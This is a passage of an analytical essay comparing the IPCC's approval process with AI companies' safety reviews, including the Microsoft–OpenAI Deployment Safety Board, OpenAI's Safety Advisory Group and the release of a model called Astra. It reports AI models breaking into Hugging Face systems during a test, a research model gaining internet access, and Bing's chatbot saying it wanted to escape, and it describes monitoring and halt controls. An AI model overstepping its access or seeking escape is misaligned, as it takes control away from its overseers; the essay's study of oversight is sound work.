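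3. The authors write a first draft from the published literature, and outside experts review it, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review a second draft. Two to four review editors per chapter, who did not write it, check how the authors handle the comments.
4. The working group's co-chairs oversee the drafting of the summary. Governments comment in writing, then meet the authors to go through it, usually for a week.
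5. Governments accept the full report.

Governments approve a summary by discussing and agreeing every line. They also accept the full report, which, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), means only that they agree it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. The cover of each full report must state that governments have accepted it "but not approved in detail".

### Who can block what

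*Governmental Approval* draws on De Pryck's observation of the panel's meetings between 2014 and 2022. Authors sit on a podium and delegates sit alphabetically by country, with the text in front of them in track changes. When a delegate asks for a change, the authors judge whether the chapters support it and often suggest other wording. If a few countries remain unhappy, they meet with the authors in an informal "huddle". A wider disagreement goes to a contact group, which meets in a separate room with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence counts as agreed when nobody asks to speak.

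| Stage | What scientists control | What governments control |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, schedule and budget | They help to draft the outline | They agree or refuse each one |
| Choice of authors | The Bureau makes the choice | They nominate candidates and elect the Bureau |
| Chapters | They write the text and answer comments | They comment, then accept the whole |
| Summary | They can resist wording that the chapters do not support | They can hold up or delete any line |

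In practice, lead authors and governments each have a veto over the summary that the written rules don't quite give them. The rules provide only that the lead authors "should be consulted" on whether the summary matches the chapters, but De Pryck writes that a change made without their consent would expose the panel to severe criticism. Under the panel's governing principles (IPCC, 2013), delegates should seek consensus and, if they fail, record the differing views. The majority could therefore approve a passage and record a lone objection in a footnote. But delegates dislike seeing their country named in the summary, and the others usually look for new wording or delete the passage.

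The authors have the least power over deletions. They can stop a false sentence by pointing to the chapter, but a summary that omits a true sentence is still consistent with the chapter. Their remaining option is to resign. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write the 2014 Synthesis Report, which combined the three groups' findings, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative".

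### The glacier error and the 2010 review

Government delegates debate only the summary line by line, and the IPCC's best-known mistake was in a chapter. In 2007, Working Group II's chapter on Asia stated that Himalayan glaciers had a very high likelihood of disappearing by 2035 if they kept receding at the current rate. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article. In January 2010, the IPCC's leaders conceded that the estimate was poorly substantiated. The date did not appear in the summary, so delegates never debated it line by line.

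The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. In its August 2010 report, the council judged the assessment process successful overall. But it found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication and that the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. It also noted that the panel had no conflict-of-interest policy, at a time when critics were attacking the chair's outside advisory work.

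Over the next two years, governments changed the IPCC's rules on the use of literature, the role of review editors and the treatment of differing scientific views. The IPCC credits the review with these changes. The panel also adopted a protocol for investigating suspected errors and correcting them. Under its new conflict-of-interest policy, leaders, authors and review editors must disclose interests that could impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Staff who evaluate an AI company's models often have such an interest because they hold shares in the company.

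### The Berlin session of April 2014

Representatives of 107 governments met in Berlin to approve Working Group III's summary, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The underlying report had 15 chapters and more than 2,000 pages. Two parts of the draft summary were the hardest to agree on.

One was a set of graphs that grouped countries' emissions by national income. The 1992 UN climate convention had instead divided the world into industrialized countries, which took on the heavier obligations, and everyone else. Grouping countries by income drew attention to the rapid growth of emissions in middle-income economies, and developing countries, especially the larger middle-income ones, objected. Negotiations for what became the Paris Agreement were under way, and the new grouping could become a basis for assigning obligations. The delegates found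 no compromise, and the graphs were removed. There were three of them, according to a post on the blog Climate Change Psychology (2014).

The other was a section on international cooperation. The economist Robert Stavins, who co-led its drafting, described what happened in a letter to the working group's co-chairs, which he published as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). The full meeting reached his section at about ten on the last Friday night and could not make progress, so the co-chairs sent it to a contact group with a two-hour limit. Several of the delegates there, perhaps most, were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, so they were judging a summary of research on their own work. They cut almost 75 percent of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Sometimes one or two countries could get a sentence removed. The full meeting approved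 what was left at about three in the morning.

Several lead authors remarked that the result should be called a summary *by* policymakers. Stavins wrote that the process had "built political credibility by sacrificing scientific integrity", though he blamed its structure and not the delegates, who were doing their jobs. In a reply of 28 April 2014, the co-chairs thanked him for raising "relevant and important questions". Stavins also stressed that governments had not changed the chapters or the Technical Summary, a longer digest that the scientists write themselves, so readers could still find the missing material there.

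### The argument over joint approval

Stavins concluded that the IPCC should stop asking governments for unanimous approval of text about international cooperation, and should direct the public to the documents that scientists control. The political scientist David Victor and two fellow report authors, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, wrote about the lost graphs in the journal *Science*. They too wanted the panel to feature the chapters and the Technical Summary more prominently, because governments are less likely to have toned down the language there.

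The same issue of *Science* carried two replies from colleagues, which PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) lists alongside Victor's article. Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, and Jan Minx, who ran the group's support staff, compared scientists to mapmakers, who chart the possible routes and where they lead, and governments to navigators, who choose among them. They argued that facts and values are too entangled for scientists to draw a useful map alone, and that governments give the map its authority by working on it. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued that the way data are presented can have political consequences even when every number is right, so authors should expect this and be ready to show the data in more than one way.

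Dubash and his colleagues have a good case about the graphs. Income is only one way to group countries, and grouping them by past emissions or by emissions per person would give a different impression of who is responsible. The graphs were hybrids in Miller's sense, and the delegates who objected were contesting the grouping, which was not a measurement. The argument is much weaker for the section on cooperation. Stavins maintained in *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up, that governments cut that text because it conflicted with their negotiating positions, not because they doubted its validity.

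De Pryck's observations suggest that both sides are partly right. She finds that most government comments make the summary clearer, and that some give abstract claims a needed "reality check". Problems arise when a sentence could weaken a country's negotiating position elsewhere. A company should expect the same from its executives, who may improve a passage on what a model can do but be poor editors of one on whether they allowed enough time to test it.

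The disagreement did not permanently divide Edenhofer and Stavins, who later wrote a paper with three others on the IPCC's assessment process (Chan, Carraro and colleagues, 2016).

### Disputes over the timetable and US participation

Governments also have to agree on when the reports will appear, and they have not done so for the seventh assessment. Many want all three working group reports in time for the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's periodic review of the world's progress, which is due to finish in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for later dates, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa. The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) reported that India, Saudi Arabia and China favoured 2029, to leave more time for research from developing countries.

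The argument for delay is reasonable. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that authors were chosen only in August 2025 and that the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028. In Cash and colleagues' terms, a rushed report risks its credibility and a late one loses its salience. But a government that expects unwelcome findings also gains from delay, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it wants a more credible report or wants to postpone the findings. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

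Delegates in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four schedules. Two would have finished all three reports by October 2028, and the other two by February or July 2029. For the sixth meeting in a row, the delegates could not agree on one. They also failed to agree a budget, because some countries thought the proposed figures favoured a particular schedule. Without a budget, the panel's staff are not allowed to spend even the money they have.

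Governments salvaged part of the 2027 budget at an online session in early December. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, called it a "severe compromise" in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries had been able to take part. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that governments put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March. Skea had said in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026. By that reckoning, the countries that wanted later dates have got them without persuading the others.

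US delegates stayed away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou in February 2025, and on January 7, 2026, President Trump announced that the country would withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the IPCC, according to Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported that this put the panel's budget under heavy pressure. American scientists can still write for the panel because observer organizations may nominate authors, and universities have formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC to do that. Because the panel answers to so many governments, it can lose a large one and keep working, though with less money.

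### Two lessons for a company

AI developers could copy the IPCC's separation between the full report and its summary. Evaluators would finalize their technical report before executives discussed the wording of any shorter document, such as a system card or one of Anthropic's risk reports. Executives could then argue over the summary without altering the evidence. The IPCC's separation is not perfect, since authors may adjust an accepted chapter to match the approved summary, but they must list those changes in writing.

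The arrangement also depends on publication. The IPCC puts its chapters online with the earlier drafts, reviewers' comments and authors' replies, so Stavins could direct readers to the material that governments had cut. If a company keeps its full report confidential, only the people allowed to read it can see the evidence left out of the summary, and they would need to include someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive.

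The second lesson is that people find it harder to disown words they have approved. In 2009 the IPCC's chair reminded a UN summit that "your own governments" had approved the latest report and so had full ownership of its contents. The effect has limits. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then had a statement added to the meeting's record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a proposal to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks. Still, it had to distance itself publicly from a text it had approved. An executive who has signed off on the sentence "we could not rule out that the model has this ability" would find it similarly awkward to claim later that nobody had raised the possibility.

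Executives will also try harder to soften a sentence if they know they will be held to it. IPCC authors can resist because rival governments are watching and because, as volunteers with jobs elsewhere, they risk little by threatening to walk out. An evaluator who made the same threat over a deleted paragraph would risk their job.

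## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

In 2021, two years into their partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint process for reviewing new models, run by a group called the Deployment Safety Board. It is the earliest well-documented example of a body for reviewing model releases at a leading AI developer. Unlike most company safety boards, it answered to two companies. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built products on its models, but each company had its own chief executive and its own reasons to worry about the other's mistakes.

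Much of the evidence about how the board worked comes from former OpenAI staff and directors, several of whom testified in *Musk v. Altman* in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whose account of the safety board was right.

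### What needed approval

Microsoft described the board in October 2023, in a document for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include adding it to a product such as the Bing search engine. Staff prepared detailed files for the board on how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. The files covered adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations where the companies thought these appropriate. Microsoft wrote that several models had gone through this process, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023.

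The description omits the board's members, the thresholds and what happened when the two companies disagreed. Former OpenAI staff and directors say that releases needed the board's approval. If so, it had more authority over decisions than the EPA's and FDA's advisory committees.

After the joint board reviewed a model, Microsoft ran its own review, testing the model again inside the finished product. At this stage, engineers could add filters and other safeguards and measure whether they worked.

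### The India test

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new Bing chatbot on users in India. Futurism reported that some of them were complaining about it on the company's support forum by late November, more than two months before the chatbot's Western launch. Their complaints resembled a conversation that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published in February 2023, in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine and declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) also covered the Indian complaints. A Microsoft spokesperson then seemed to confirm to Futurism that the company had been testing the chatbot earlier than people had realized.

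Later accounts identified the model as GPT-4. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the *New Yorker* based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarized their findings that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the joint safety board's clearance.

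A month later Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, confirmed in court testimony that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

Microsoft's public statements from 2023 are compatible with Campbell's testimony if the joint board's review came after the Indian test and before the wider release. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had thoroughly assessed the chatbot's technology before releasing it, Semafor reported. In its document for the UK government, Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed GPT-4 and that experts had tested Bing Chat over numerous rounds before a "limited release preview". It did not mention the Indian users there.

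The test itself was arguably reasonable. Trying a product on a small group first is a normal way to find faults, and Microsoft lists gradual release among the steps it took to manage Bing Chat's risks. Campbell herself said the model did not present a huge risk. She objected to the precedent, because she wanted the company to have "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably" before models became more powerful.

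The defence is weaker than it looks, though. A small trial makes a product safer only if someone acts on the complaints. According to the *New Yorker*, the users did not know they were trying GPT-4, and the chatbot later launched with problems much like those some of them had reported.

### Three features and one approval

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose directors controlled a for-profit company. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. According to the same account, Altman also did not tell the directors about the India test.

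The failure was in what the directors heard, which left them thinking that a review had cleared the other two features when it had not. They therefore had no reason to ask what was holding those features up. The account includes no claim that OpenAI released them without approval, so on the evidence so far this was not a bypass.

Toner made a similar but broader complaint on a podcast, saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the directors and in some cases lied to them, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She repeated the ChatGPT account at the trial. According to Lopatto (2026), she was not surprised that nobody had told her, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things".

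Her testimony makes it more believable that the directors were poorly informed about the safety board's work, but it does not establish what Altman knew when he described the three approvals. He may have been careless, or have expected approvals that never came. In either case, the directors were misinformed, and Toner discovered this only later.

### GPT-4 Turbo

The third dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified in a video deposition that the court watched on May 6, 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No".

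Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati reached that view after speaking to Altman and then checking with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Kwon's account differed from Altman's, so to be safe, Murati made sure the model went through the board.

She said the two accounts "were not the same thing", which leaves some doubt about whether Altman lied. He could have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon could have changed his mind.

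Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had described the same dispute in a 52-page memo to three of the directors before they dismissed Altman. One heading accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. But the memo does not independently confirm the accusation. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him under oath in October 2025, Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that part of the memo had come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but he had heard it only secondhand.

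Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true and comment on it. Schizer replied that a board of directors cannot accept such conduct.

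Murati's account is the better evidence on whether the review took place, because she was describing her own actions. She also accused Altman of lying in the same testimony, so she had little reason to invent a review that made the release look better. If she is right, the safety board saw GPT-4 Turbo only because a senior executive doubted what her boss had told her.

### The dismissal of November 2023

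OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". TechCrunch counts the India test among the red flags behind the dismissal. The witnesses put less weight on any one episode. Toner testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candor. Murati had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo, according to The Verge (2026), and she described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her concern that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

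On these accounts, the safety board mattered to the directors as a test of whether they could rely on what Altman told them. Their reason for acting was not that a dangerous model had escaped review. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that their job was to oversee the for-profit company and that "our primary way to do that was being called into question". The directors did not trust the information they received enough to make informed decisions. Unlike the EPA administrator, who can read the clean air committee's letters, they seem to have learned of the joint board's decisions largely from Altman, whose releases it was reviewing.

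After the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees, who were about to get a chance to sell shares, began to side with him, and Microsoft worked to restore the status quo. He returned within days, and the directors who had opposed him stepped down. Murati supported his return despite her complaints, and later testified that the company had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Microsoft, which had run the India test without approval, helped bring back the chief executive who reportedly had not told the directors about it.

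### Separate reviews

In December 2023 OpenAI announced an advisory group of its own that would review safety reports and send them to both the executives and the directors. The directors could reverse the executives' decisions, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*. Sending the reports to both groups would make it harder for one person to misreport an approval. Since 2024 the directors have also had a Safety and Security Committee, which has authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models, according to OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025).

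It is unclear whether OpenAI and Microsoft kept the joint board alongside these arrangements. In October 2023, Microsoft still expected the process to "evolve over time".

By Microsoft's account at the time, its separate product review was part of a larger structure. Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chaired a Responsible AI Council, which brought together senior leaders and staff from research, engineering and policy to settle difficult questions. Microsoft also had an AI Red Team, whose testers were independent of the groups building models and products, and was setting up processes to ensure that the team examined every high-risk generative AI product. These arrangements may have changed since.

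A product review can catch faults that a review of the underlying model would miss, such as a filter that fails in a particular search engine. But if it is the only review, the company again decides alone, with no partner formally able to object, and the leaders who settle the hard cases are also responsible for the products' success.

### Releases that nobody submits

A safety board's approval right covers only the releases that reach it. Having two companies involved should have helped in India, since OpenAI reportedly saw a problem with the test and told Microsoft. But Microsoft already had the model and owned the search engine, so it could go ahead without OpenAI's help, and the joint board had no practical way to stop it. Requiring board approval before OpenAI handed over a new model might have given the board that power, but it would also have slowed the testing that Microsoft needed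 to do inside its own products.

The rules on scope may have been part of the problem. Under Microsoft's 2023 wording, a model that reached a threshold needed review before its first release or downstream deployment. A trial on members of the public looks like a deployment, but a product team in a hurry could call it an experiment. GPT-4 Turbo raised the question of whether a new version of a model the board had already reviewed needed its own review. Altman could have argued in good faith that a faster, cheaper version added no new danger. That claim was partly technical, but how much change should trigger a new review was a choice about risk. By Murati's account, Altman presented the answer as a legal finding, which made it harder for a technical executive to dispute.

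Somebody has to decide which releases need review, because a board that reviewed every small update would soon have no time for the important ones. This becomes a problem when the person deciding also wants the release. OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework has its own rules about which models it covers, but someone still has to apply them to each model. The FDA must at least give written reasons when it doesn't send a drug with a new active ingredient to an advisory committee. If Altman had been required to give the safety board a written explanation, its members could have checked with Kwon.

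Toner's testimony suggests why skipping a review matters even when the model is harmless. She compared making AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. If she is right, a company can't show afterwards that a release was safe just by citing a test score, and much of the reassurance has to come from following the review process. Schizer made a similar point in court: "if something needs to be subject to safety review, it needs to happen."

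A bypass is also hard to detect from the outside. If executives consult the board and override its advice, a member can still leak that advice or a court can request it, but if they never consult the board, it may have no record of the release. Microsoft's statement that the joint board had reviewed "several frontier models" doesn't show how many it should have reviewed. To identify missed reviews, an outsider would need to compare a list of the board's reviews with a list of every release and public trial.

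## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI announced the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, a month after Altman's dismissal and return. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as an internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. The group reviews evidence about the most dangerous abilities of new models and recommends safeguards. Unlike the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft, it belongs to OpenAI alone, and OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decisions on its membership and its advice.

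### From test results to a decision

The framework covers three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

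Evaluators begin with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. The evaluators use a version of the model that rarely refuses and try to get as much out of it as a determined attacker could. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any context the group needs to interpret them. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment.

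If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguards work and estimates the remaining risk. The group also considers dangerous models that other companies have already released. If a competitor releases one without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

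The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend changes. In the framework, OpenAI says the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This makes some sense, because advice given without regard to the launch schedule may go unread. But OpenAI is also asking the advisers to consider the executive's convenience before the executive has seen their findings.

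The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf.

### The rules in Appendix B

Under Appendix B of the framework, OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and the role is expected to rotate.

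Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI explains that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning to block a decision by dragging out the debate. A group that could delay its advice forever would in effect have a veto, but a deadline would have prevented that without letting leadership bypass the group. The framework calls for the group to review every covered release, yet it lets the chief executive go ahead without that review, so it would be hard to prove that a bypass broke the rules.

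*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes the first version's plan for the group to send its reports to leadership and the directors at the same time. The 2025 version drops that plan. Instead, the directors' safety committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, while the full board has the power to reverse decisions. But directors may not know that there is something to ask about, as Helen Toner's experience with the three GPT-4 features suggests.

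The group itself approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to disaster, and has the final say when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, to major new agents that only its staff will use, and to minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The group's power to settle doubtful cases partly fixes the weakness that GPT-4 Turbo exposed, but somebody still has to tell the group about them.

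Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. An evaluator can therefore check whether a finding reached the chief executive.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own framework required, and so of breaking California's new AI safety law. The safeguards guard against misalignment, which here means a model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI denied the accusation, arguing that the requirement applied only to models that could also carry out long tasks without human direction, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

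The text partly supports each side. In the column that lists required safeguards for a High cybersecurity model, OpenAI calls for protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The column beside it, which explains the danger, refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The critics' reading is more natural, because a company would normally state a condition in the requirement itself. But OpenAI's reading fits the stated reason for the rule, because a model that can't pursue a goal for long is less likely to escape its controls and do serious damage.

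The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final say on whether a model is covered, but does not specify who settles disputes about which safeguards a covered model needs. In practice, OpenAI interpreted its own rule after the fact and in its own favour, and it seems to have kept to that interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the framework required safeguards for internal use of Astra because of its hacking skills "and ability to act autonomously".

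### How Astra reached release

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but its test results began to worry OpenAI soon afterwards. On August 7, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

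OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activity with the model that did not yet meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

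Several delays overlapped that month, with different causes. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. OpenAI later said this pause followed the Hugging Face incident. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while researchers used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. Many Astra jobs also had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems.

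The two-week pause is therefore weak evidence that the Safety Advisory Group can stop training, because a security incident prompted it. The extra restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the framework affected what the company did. They included new monitoring, which OpenAI estimated used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

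On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large run, which was meant for future versions of Astra. On September 1 it designated Astra Critical and, in the same post, declared the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

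The evidence for the Critical finding was strong but not entirely consistent. In one trial described in the system card, Astra had to break into a widely used browser without hints from the experts supervising it. It succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It then needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In another trial, it took less than 12 hours to find a way to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system.

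Irregular, an outside security company, set Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A model can meet the Critical definition by developing working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. One browser and one operating system may or may not count as "many", and Irregular evidently interpreted "fully hardened" more strictly. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the more cautious answer, which put it at some disadvantage.

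### What the group did

The system card describes only a small role for the Safety Advisory Group. In the section on safeguards, OpenAI writes that an internal report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Apparently the group recommended release and leadership agreed, but the sentence doesn't specify whether the group attached conditions or whether any members objected.

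OpenAI's posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1 do not mention the group. Under the framework, the group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it should have been central to the August 6 conclusion and the September 1 designation. It may well have been, but the posts attribute both to "we", which could mean the group, the chief executive or a meeting of everyone concerned.

### Whether OpenAI kept to its framework

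In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. OpenAI's own statements indicate that the update was late. On August 18, 2026, when it could no longer rule out that level for Astra, it still described the update as future work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the work was under way. Neither the September 1 post nor the launch overview mentions a new version.

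An expectation is somewhat weaker than a promise, and Astra's abilities may have arrived sooner than OpenAI had planned for. But rules are written in advance so that a company can settle them before it has a finished product to release, and OpenAI worked out what a Critical model required while it was preparing to sell one.

The framework also has a stronger rule for models that reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version contains no such standard, and its appendix illustrates safeguards only for the High level.

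OpenAI stopped only the Astra jobs that fell short of its new security requirements and let the others continue. It could reasonably say that those requirements were the missing standard, and that in early August it could not rule out that the model was Critical but had not yet found that it was. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged that it had met it and released the model, all within four weeks. Outsiders have only a public summary of the Safeguards Report to check that judgment.

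### Two frameworks with different definitions

When OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents overlap, but they define harm differently and attach different consequences to it.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own rules | Compliance with Californian and EU rules |
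| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 for most risks |
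| If safeguards fall short | No release at High; development must also stop at Critical until standards exist | No release until further measures reduce the risk |
| Changes to the rules | The group reviews them and advises leadership | The group is one of several parties that may propose them; the legal department oversees the process |

An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe harm under the newer document but not under the older one. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The 2026 document returns to the subject by covering harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. For cyber and biological risks, the 2026 document's top two tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word.

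The legal document adds little to the Safety Advisory Group's power. OpenAI draws on the group's recommendations, and on outside experts where appropriate, when it writes its justification for accepting a model's remaining risks. The document refers readers to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, so the chief executive's authority is unchanged. OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days of making a material change to the document, but it does not have to explain publicly why it overrode the group.

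### New reviews since September

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks to earlier stages. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI dated September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a full safety case of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. The company called a full safety case an aspiration, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of ability and are harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

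That post appeared during another pause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes the pause and the company's new rules. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It has introduced safety cases and trains frontier models without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

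The review before staff use matters because the older process concentrated on release. By the time a model is released, employees may have worked with it for weeks, and the company has spent most of the money. Astra had already gone through an early version of this review. OpenAI made it pass alignment tests before internal use and at first restricted which staff could use it. Even with this earlier review, the chief executive can still reject the group's advice or decide without it, unless the rewritten framework replaces Appendix B.

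### The six questions

OpenAI's leadership chooses the group's members and can remove a difficult one by letting a one-year term expire. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to keep perspectives fresh, which is reasonable. But a member who opposes a launch in spring may need the chief executive's approval to keep the seat that autumn. Since the members are OpenAI leaders, they presumably depend on the same person for their main jobs.

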